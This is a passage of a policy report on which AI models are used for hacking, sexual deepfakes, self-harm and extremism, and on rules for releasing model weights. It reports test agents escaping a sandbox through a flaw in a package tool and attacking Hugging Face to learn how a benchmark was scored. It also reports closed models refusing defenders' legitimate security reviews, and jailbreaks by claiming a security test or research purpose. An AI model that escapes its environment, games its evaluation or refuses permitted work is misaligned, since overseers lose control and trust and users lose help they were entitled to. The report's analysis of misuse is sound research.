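Suppose criminals carry out 200 attacks with mainstream services and 600 with private models. If investigators identify the model in 30% of the mainstream attacks and 2% of the private ones, they will record 60 mainstream cases and 12 private ones. Judging by those records, mainstream services would appear to be used in five times as many attacks as private models, although they were used in only a third as many.

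The skew is probably worse for more skilled attackers. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid being watched. Anthropic's data would then understate what the most capable attackers do. Propaganda and fraud are even harder to trace to a model than hacking, because a comment or scam message can be copied and pasted without any sign of which model wrote it.

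Providers also decide what to publish. A company may prefer to report a campaign it stopped early over one it missed for months. The number of cases it reports depends on how many investigators it employs, so a company that publishes few cases may have little abuse on its service or may not be looking for it. A rise in published cases can come from better detection as well as from more abuse.

### Evidence that does not depend on a provider

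Investigators can identify the model an attacker used by examining the attacker's machine. Whatever the model, the machine is likely to hold its name, the address that software sent requests to, or the weights. Several of the best-documented cases came to light this way, usually because the attacker was careless.

| Campaign | Models identified | How investigators learned of them |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 companies | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | OALABS obtained the hacker's working files |
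| South Korean banks | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash, also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | CrowdStrike analysed files linked to the attacker's servers |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and another commercial model | Bot Mutiny reports that CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts from an exposed server |

The second model in the Vapor Panda case appears in CrowdStrike's own account, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Three cases are far too few to estimate proportions, but they suggest that attackers combine models from different companies rather than using only open or only closed ones. The security company Deepwatch describes another campaign that combined models, in which suspected Chinese state hackers targeting Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan used DeepSeek-v4-pro to plan and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands.

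Even these files do not always show which model produced an answer, because Claude Code can work with other companies' models, as it did with GLM-5.3 and Grok in the South Korean case. News reports say that the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell stolen Korean data and had it write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but those answers may have come from Claude or from another model. The CV led CrowdStrike to a possible suspect, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), but the attacker's identity remains unconfirmed.

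Seized computers would be better evidence than servers that attackers forgot to protect, because police also catch people who were careful online but made a mistake elsewhere. In the case Sophos studied, investigators could prove the use of AI only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device they could examine. Court files could add the offender's account of why they chose a model, and lawyers can challenge that evidence. But court files usually become available years later, when the models are out of date.

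Malware that contacts a model while it runs is another source of evidence of which models are used. It has to contain or fetch the address of the service it uses, and often a key, so analysts who collect it can see whether it calls a mainstream provider, a hosting company or a model on the infected computer. This would work well for such malware, but it wouldn't identify the model when a person uses a chatbot to write ordinary code and then deletes the conversation.

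Forum studies show what criminals discuss and buy, including those who haven't been caught. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Telling it "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks" was sometimes enough. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malicious code researchers had seen wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. Tools such as ARTEX have since reduced the skill they need. Forum users boast and advertise, so their posts are better evidence of interest than of successful attacks.

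Researchers could combine these sources to estimate how much misuse providers miss. If police seized 50 computers that had been used to commit crimes with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned 20 of the accounts involved, OpenAI's detection rate would be around 40% for offenders of that kind. Researchers could also use the same computers to count how many of the offenders had used private models. Police and providers would have to cooperate, but the study would give a better picture of how much offenders use mainstream and private models than another year of separate misuse reports.

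### When closed models refused to help the defenders

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking ability. According to TechNode (2026), the test environment gave them no general internet access, only a tool for installing software packages. One model found a previously unknown flaw in that tool and used it to reach the open internet. It then worked out that Hugging Face probably hosted material related to the benchmark, and attacked the company to get it.

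Early accounts described the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR's later investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to break into Hugging Face, so the case is evidence about how a developer handles its own models rather than about criminal misuse.

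After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face needed to make sense of tens of thousands of automated actions. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that these "did not work" because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish responding to an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

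Andrew Ng's team had a similar problem outside an emergency. Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes the team's attempts to get a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he helped create. The team tried Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible lines of attack, then refused to go further. In one of the two attempts, the service tried to switch the team to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng says several security officers have told him they share this frustration.

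Ng was promoting OpenWorker and arguing against restrictions on open models, and he doesn't describe what the review found. But his experience fits the older study of student defenders, in which models often refused legitimate requests. In the autumn attacks, hackers told DeepSeek's models that they were running a security test and met no noticeable resistance, while people checking their own code on closed services had to stop.

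OpenAI's offer to approve defenders in advance could narrow this difference, but a company already under attack can't wait for approval. Companies could instead check before an attack whether their usual model will analyse attack logs, and arrange access to an open-weight model if it won't. A small organisation without the machines to run an open-weight model would probably have to rent one from a hosting company, and would lose the privacy that Hugging Face kept.

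## Which models are behind sexual, self-harm and violent content

Better models make hacking easier, but even a weak model can make a fake nude from a photograph, encourage someone who is suicidal or praise a plan for an attack. The largest known wave of fake sexual images came from Grok, a mainstream service. Offenders who make child sexual abuse material mostly prefer open models that they run on their own machines. The best-known cases of self-harm and violence involve mainstream chatbots, though it is often unclear whether the chatbot changed what happened.

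### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The account posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Grok made about 4.6 million images over the 11 days that CCDH studied, which implies that roughly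 three million were sexualised.

CCDH's sample was large enough that sampling error could change its total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The two estimates differ mainly because CCDH also counted men and children, and because the newspaper was more cautious.

CCDH's figure for children, reported as 23,000 in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, is less certain because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. CCDH also didn't assess whether people had consented to the edits (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*), so three million is not a count of victims.

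These were failures of an image tool, and people could exploit them by typing a request on a social network they already used. They did not need special hardware or an uncensored model. At CCDH's rate, Grok made about 270,000 sexualised images each day that X left the feature running.

X first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. It restricted the feature on 14 January, more than two weeks after the requests began. That month, X and xAI limited the image tools to paying users, blocked them where they were illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs.

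Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case nine months later, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). A mainstream provider can switch off a harmful feature in a day, but the scandal shows that it may be slow to do so, and a regulator's investigation takes far longer than the harm takes to occur.

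### Offenders who avoid mainstream tools

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material to get it removed. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). It also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (Internet Watch Foundation, *Harm without limits*, 2026). It placed 65% of the 2025 AI-generated videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

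The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the totals depend partly on where the charity's analysts look and what the public reports. A more thorough search could explain some of the rise in images, but hardly a 260-fold increase in videos. Open video models also became much more widely available in 2025.

These numbers aren't comparable with CCDH's 23,000, because CCDH extrapolated from a sample and counted sexualised images whether or not they were illegal. The IWF's analysts assess each item they find against British law.

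The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for these offenders. They run offline, accept any prompt and have no effective moderation. Offenders also trade small add-on files that adapt an image model to depict a particular person. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some based on images of known victims.

On the forums that analysts watch, offenders advise each other not to use online tools such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Some forums ban members who try. The offenders worry that a company will keep records and that the police will trace them.

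Saxe lacked this kind of evidence when he argued that logging deters hackers, and it doesn't transfer easily to hacking. A hacker can tell a provider that he is testing his own company's security, while a person who asks for sexual images of a child has no such excuse. Fear of being logged probably deters people most when the request itself is plainly criminal.

The evidence also comes from people who care enough about anonymity to use a dark-web forum. Someone less careful might use a mainstream tool and never post the result there. In January 2026 one forum user shared 16 images he claimed to have made with Grok Imagine. Analysts judged three of them illegal but couldn't verify where they came from.

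Mainstream chatbots can still contribute indirectly. IWF analysts found forum users discussing how to hide their purpose from closed chatbots and get help setting up image models on their own computers, where the models run unmoderated.

The forum discussions are fairly strong evidence that lack of restriction matters more than reach for this group of offenders, since they give up an easier tool to avoid its provider. The total amount of material they make is unknown because many keep their models offline or share them over encrypted networks that the IWF can't see.

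### Nudification tools

Nudification tools, which turn a photograph into a fake nude, fall between Grok and the dark-web forums because many use open image models, but people can often reach them through an ordinary website.

In June 2026 the news site Transformer found that one Hugging Face user was hosting more than a dozen add-on files for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* says the targets included sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The files were designed for BigLust, an image model that people mainly use for pornography, and none had an age check. They broke Hugging Face's ban on sexual content made without consent. Hugging Face had removed some similar files after an investigation the year before, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face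 hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that others by the same users stayed up.

A person who downloads such a file needs a suitable model and computer to use it. Hugging Face also offers Spaces, where people can try a model in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a report by the non-profit AI Forensics, examines how the site contributes to fake sexual images. On 25 June, the group's researchers asked nine of the most popular image editors on Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

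The test was small and didn't measure how often people use the editors for this purpose. Hugging Face can cut off access to a model on Spaces because it runs in the company's cloud, but it can't do that with a downloaded file. Open weights made these editors easier to build, but they remained available because Hugging Face didn't block them. In July a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face what it would do about tools on its site that people were using to make sexual deepfakes of women and children.

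Open tools have also widened the range of targets. Earlier research on nudification sites and model collections found that most targets were female celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, found that open-source tools and users who make images for one another had extended the practice to ordinary people. Private individuals may never learn that the images exist.

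Schoolchildren are among both the targets and the perpetrators. In a British survey cited by the IWF, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images spread through Telegram networks that covered more than 200 schools, universities and even the military, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Children typically use whatever is easiest, so for them how widely a simple app is available matters more than whether its model runs privately.

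British children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software. Reports also depend on whether a child knows about the image and is willing to tell anyone, so the figures are a poor measure of how common the abuse is. They also don't show which models made the images.

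### Sexual role-play in text

Sexual text is much harder to count, and the evidence about the models behind it is weaker. Much of it is legal and harmless. NPR reports that several people on X told others they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. Members of r/LocalLLaMA use uncensored language models for erotic fiction. The harm begins when a service involves children or depicts real people without their consent.

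Companion chatbots are designed to keep up a relationship with the user, and the IWF has found some that play children and invite users to act out abuse. Over two months in 2025, it dealt with 17 reports of illegal AI-generated images on one website offering such chatbots. The site was on the ordinary web, but the images appeared only to visitors who arrived by a particular route. The charity had no legal authority to test whether the chatbots could make such images themselves, so its findings cover only what the site displayed.

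A mainstream company can fail in a similar way. Character.AI lets users create characters for others to talk to. A tester there posed as a 15-year-old girl, and a character whose description gave it predatory traits flattered her and asked about her sexual experience. The platform had published this character and let it talk to someone who said she was a child. The tester had chosen an obviously dangerous character, however, so this doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would meet one.

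The malicious applications that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified were all for erotic role-play or storytelling, so developers of such services evidently value models that don't refuse. But a website also makes the model available to people who would never install one, and gives the authorities a company or server to pursue. Lack of restriction and easy access both seem to contribute to this content, but there isn't enough evidence to say which contributes more.

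### Self-harm and dependence

Some parents who accuse chatbots of encouraging self-harm have sued the companies that make them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its characters. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, though it has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

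A lawsuit gives one side's account, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Saved conversations can show a court what the teenager wrote and how the chatbot replied, which is more than investigators know about most misuse of AI, but they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them may have already been in distress, and some probably got useful help. But if ChatGPT responded badly to only 1% of them, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

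Dependence is harder to separate from the loneliness that may lead to it. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants largely chose how long to talk to it, so people who were already lonely may have talked more.

Very little evidence exists about unmoderated companions. A model on a home computer has no provider to notice that a user is in danger, check the user's age or suggest a crisis line. The over-friendly encouragement that Samuel Hunter saw in abliterated models would be especially dangerous for someone who is suicidal. This suggests that each conversation with an unmoderated companion carries more risk, but nobody has measured how much more.

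Even if 5% of the people who use private companions had suicidal conversations in a given week, more than 30 times the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, private companions would need 24 million users to match the 1.2 million people who have such conversations with ChatGPT. For self-harm, the number of users therefore probably matters more than the rate per user. This conclusion is only moderately secure because cases involving private models may go unreported. A family that finds a private model on a child's computer may have no company to sue and no reason to publish the conversations.

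### Violence and extremism

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) gave the demonstration that alarmed Andy Ogles. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) says that NCITE's research shows extremists increasingly turning to uncensored models. NCITE (2026) describes the session as a demonstration of the harmful material such models can generate, which does not show how often extremists use them.

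Public examples of that use are rare and hard to check. NPR reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a message in a pro-ISIS chat room from someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower. The claim shows that the idea appeals to some extremists, but people in such chat rooms boast, and an anonymous message isn't proof that the model existed or answered correctly.

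The best comparison of models is the pilot benchmark that Adam Hadley describes in *Guardrails Under Test*. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The testers asked each question once, without jailbreaks or retries after a refusal. They worded each request three ways: with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research.

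The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the material. They complied 17% of the time when a request stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the same request was presented as research. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about planning and avoiding detection.

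Whether a model was open or closed didn't determine how safe it was. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best. But two models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. That is at least five times the average rate when an extremist states his purpose honestly, and a little over twice the average when he claims to be a researcher. Removing refusals clearly matters, but less for people who are willing to lie about their purpose.

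Hadley also tested the objection that terrorists could find everything with a search engine. His team used software to run equivalent web searches and graded how much the models' answers added. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on. Each model answered about 90 prompts, so one bad answer is weak evidence of how often a model fails. No one tested whether a beginner could have carried out the instructions, and many plots fail at that stage.

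Other researchers have argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, because terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley agrees, but thinks that an uncensored model on private hardware fits this description almost perfectly. That is true of small models, but the strongest ones need expensive machines, and a free chatbot on a phone is simpler than either. If terrorists choose what is most convenient, many will use a mainstream service until it refuses them or they start to worry about the records it keeps.

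### Attackers who used mainstream chatbots

Known cases fit that expectation. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a notable rise in extremists using AI to research and prepare attacks. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* gives examples of attacks and foiled plots from the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack. These cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

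Saying a model is "linked" to a death is a weaker claim than blaming the model for it. Blame requires that the attacker asked the model for help, that it gave help he could use, and that this help changed what he did. Most public cases establish only that the attacker asked. A teenager who attempted a stabbing at a police station in Tira, Israel, in March 2025 had allegedly asked ChatGPT about possible attacks. A person needs no instructions to use a knife, and AI Incident Database (2026) notes that public reporting doesn't establish what ChatGPT replied or whether it helped.

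In a French case, investigators allege that a Tunisian man used ChatGPT to research explosives for an attack in Paris, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious.

Mainstream chatbots, which anyone can open on a phone, can give the second kind of help. In December 2025, researchers from CCDH and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and told chatbots that they were children who wanted to carry out violent attacks. ChatGPT assisted in 61% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, and Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's chatbot also gave detailed advice at times. The 61% isn't comparable with the compliance rates in Hadley's benchmark, because the prompts and grading were different.

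Hadley expects the greater danger to come from people who radicalise themselves. Over a long conversation, a chatbot could settle such a person's doubts or make him feel that someone takes his plan seriously, even if it never gave him instructions for a weapon. This resembles what the parents allege in the self-harm cases, and it is just as hard to prove. Investigators would need the whole conversation and, ideally, evidence of what the person intended before it began.

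The wide reach of mainstream chatbots best explains why they appear in the known plots. Lack of restriction matters more for how much help a determined person gets from each request. Confidence in both points should be low, because police can find a ChatGPT account on a suspect's phone more easily than they can reconstruct what he asked a model he has since deleted. Hadley also points out that the cases now reaching court reflect choices people made months or years ago. Tools such as Heretic made uncensored models easy to produce only in late 2025.

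## Rules and proposals on releasing model weights

As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China have no general ban on publishing a model's weights. Most existing rules concern large developers. The rules rarely apply to hobbyists who download a model, remove its refusals and upload the result, although hobbyists make many of the uncensored models in circulation.

### The EU's exemption for open models

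The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes the large language models in this debate. The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or company that develops a model and places it on the European market. Article 53 gives every provider four tasks:

1. keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see
2. give information about the model to companies that build products on it
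3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a summary of the training material

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to draw up technical documentation for regulators or provide information to companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, Article 54 also exempts it from appointing a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

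A developer can lose this exemption by making money from the model. According to the news site PPC Land, this includes charging businesses for a licence, even if hobbyists get it free. It also includes collecting personal data from people who want access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A developer could therefore check who is downloading a risky model and keep the exemption, as long as the checks are only for security.

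The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Act presumes such risk if the model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models based on their capabilities. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

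Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a closed model can comply by switching it off, but a developer that has published a model's weights can only delete its own page and ask hosting sites to delete theirs.

Foreign developers have the same duties if they place a model on the European market, which under the Act includes offering it for direct download. Under the guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that uploads a model to another company's site, such as Hugging Face, remains its provider, so the duties don't pass to the site. According to Freshfields, a foreign developer can avoid these duties if it clearly excludes European use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

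The presumption of systemic risk could miss some of the models that security researchers worry about most. A common estimate of the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights for each token, so by this estimate Z.ai would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to pass 10^25 operations. If Z.ai used fewer, the Commission would have to designate the model based on its abilities. That takes longer than applying a compute threshold, and people can download the weights in the meantime.

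### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model can also become a provider, but only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose someone removes the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights by retraining it on 10 million tokens. The retraining takes

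6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations

If the original took 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is about 3 × 10^24, and the retraining falls short of it by a factor of roughly 800,000. Both calculations use the same number of weights, so to reach the threshold, the person would have to retrain the model on a third as much text as its developer used, or about 8 trillion tokens in this example. Abliteration is even further from the threshold because it involves no retraining.

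Often nobody outside the company knows how much computing the original model took. For such cases, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives substitute thresholds of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times the computing used for the retraining in the example.

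The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) says the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold, and reads the guidelines as allowing case-by-case judgement. The Commission could therefore, in principle, treat a much smaller change as significant. But the FAQ describes the threshold as a way to keep most modifications outside the rules, so the rules are unlikely to apply to a maker of uncensored models.

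The computing threshold protects hospitals and start-ups that adapt a model to their own work. Lowering it enough to cover people who remove a model's refusals would cover these organizations too, because a hospital that trains a model on its own records may use far more computing than someone who removes refusals with Heretic. A rule aimed at uncensored models would have to depend on what the change does or how the maker advertises the model.

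Crossing the threshold wouldn't prevent publication either. For most models, the new provider only has to document the modification.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. The developer must publish a report on each new model of this size and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

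A developer that publishes an honest framework and follows it can still release any weights it likes. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a version of the test for added risk. It excludes information that a model provides if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audits could matter for open weights if auditors examine what a model can do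 after someone removes its safeguards, because checking how well the company's filters work would reveal little about a downloaded copy.

Neither California's nor New York's law exempts foreign developers, though New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated in the state. Collecting a fine from a company without American assets would be hard. Many foreign models may also have been trained with too little computation for these laws to apply. By the estimate above, GLM-5.3 would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the number that would bring it under the European presumption.

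In practice, the California, New York and Illinois laws don't cover someone who alters a model at home. On the most natural reading of California's law, a person becomes a frontier developer only by personally using enough computing to train a frontier model. An uncensored copy of a frontier model still counts as a frontier model there, because the law includes the original training run when it measures a modified model's size. The main duties in New York's and Illinois's laws fall on large companies.

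### Washington and closed models

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew.

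In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open models.

Closed models then became the first to face a sudden restriction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The shutdown lasted two weeks. Anthropic then got limited permission to release Mythos 5, according to Kitson (2026) in *US AI restrictions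 could give Chinese competitors an edge*. It later put Fable models back on general sale.

The order raised the question of whether sending a request to a model on an American computer counts as receiving an export, since the weights stay on that computer. The order also did not restrict downloadable models. American export rules mostly don't apply to published software and information. Anyone in the world could download GLM-5.2 in the same month that the government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

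Soon after the order, critics writing in Lawfare called it a fallacy that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead. They also rejected the common argument that the country shouldn't regulate AI at home because China won't. But the June order showed that the government can stop a closed model within hours, which no government could do to published weights. That is an advantage of closed models when a danger appears suddenly, although the shutdown also cut off every lawful customer.

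### Chinese models in the United States

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. The list names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. Uren thought some Chinese technology companies would almost certainly be added to it.

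The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a more limited response that combines restrictions on government purchases, support for American open models and technical measures against distillation. For instance, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation because people were using such edits to extract the model's reasoning.

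*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, lists security warnings among the other options and suggests that an Entity List designation would effectively block American access to a company's technology. But Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to investigate the attack on its systems in July 2026, even though the Commerce Department had put the company on the list in January 2025. The list controls what Americans supply to a company, which can make chips harder for it to get, but it isn't designed to stop Americans from downloading files the company has published.

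Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the industry letter in response to the threats. The signatories argue that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). That argument applies to limits on American open models. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would drive American users away from them and burden the businesses and defenders that now rely on them.

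### China's draft export rules

China has strict rules for AI services offered to the public, including political censorship and identity checks, but until this autumn it had done little to control the release of weights abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that openness suited Beijing because it spread Chinese technology, attracted investors and talent to start-ups, and put pressure on expensive American competitors. Open releases also let others supply the computing power when Chinese companies were short of chips.

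Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents can use them. He argues that anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens online has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, whatever model wrote the message. He thinks a growing threat to China's own computer systems is a more plausible trigger.

Two months later, the government's proposals partly bore him out. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The commerce ministry's notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministries took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer or license a listed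 technology to someone abroad, naming the recipient, the country and the intended use.

The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and make it mutate. Exporting AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws would require a licence. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences and could export almost as soon as they filed. The draft would therefore restrict open-source releases much less than readers might expect from the headline number of 23.

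It is unclear how the draft rules would treat a general model that is very good at hacking. Z.ai could publish the successor to GLM-5.3 almost at once if officials treat it as an ordinary open-source release, but couldn't publish it abroad at all if they decide that it contains banned malicious-code technology. GLM-5.3 itself is already public and appears to be outside the draft rules.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) describes a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, the rules would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. The post also says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and obtained the right to release models as open source and license them abroad. Neither company had confirmed this when Reuters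 asked.

China's proposals cover models that companies deploy overseas but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In June, by contrast, Washington restricted foreigners' use of a model on American computers but did not restrict published weights. China's approach is better suited to the risk from released models, which nobody can recall, though its rules also serve economic and political ends. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it could.

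### What the proposals would do

People who want to go further have proposed very different measures, and some of them bind nobody who publishes a model.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it could stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or licence above a danger threshold | Developers | Publication of models that are too dangerous without safeguards | Less open research, competition and private use |
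| Delayed release with early access for defenders | Developers | Attacks on flaws that owners fix during the delay | Lost sales, and an advantage for the chosen partners |
| Tampering tests before release | Developers | Releases by developers that don't know the worst case | Specialist staff and time |
| Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies | Companies that share files, run models or rent out chips | Easy downloads and misuse on rented machines | Checks on many lawful customers |
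| Public monitoring of released models | Mainly a public body | Nothing directly, though it gives earlier warning | A modest research budget |
| Spending on defence | Taxpayers and owners of computer systems | Attacks by any model, or by people without one | Probably the largest bill of all |

### Bans and licences

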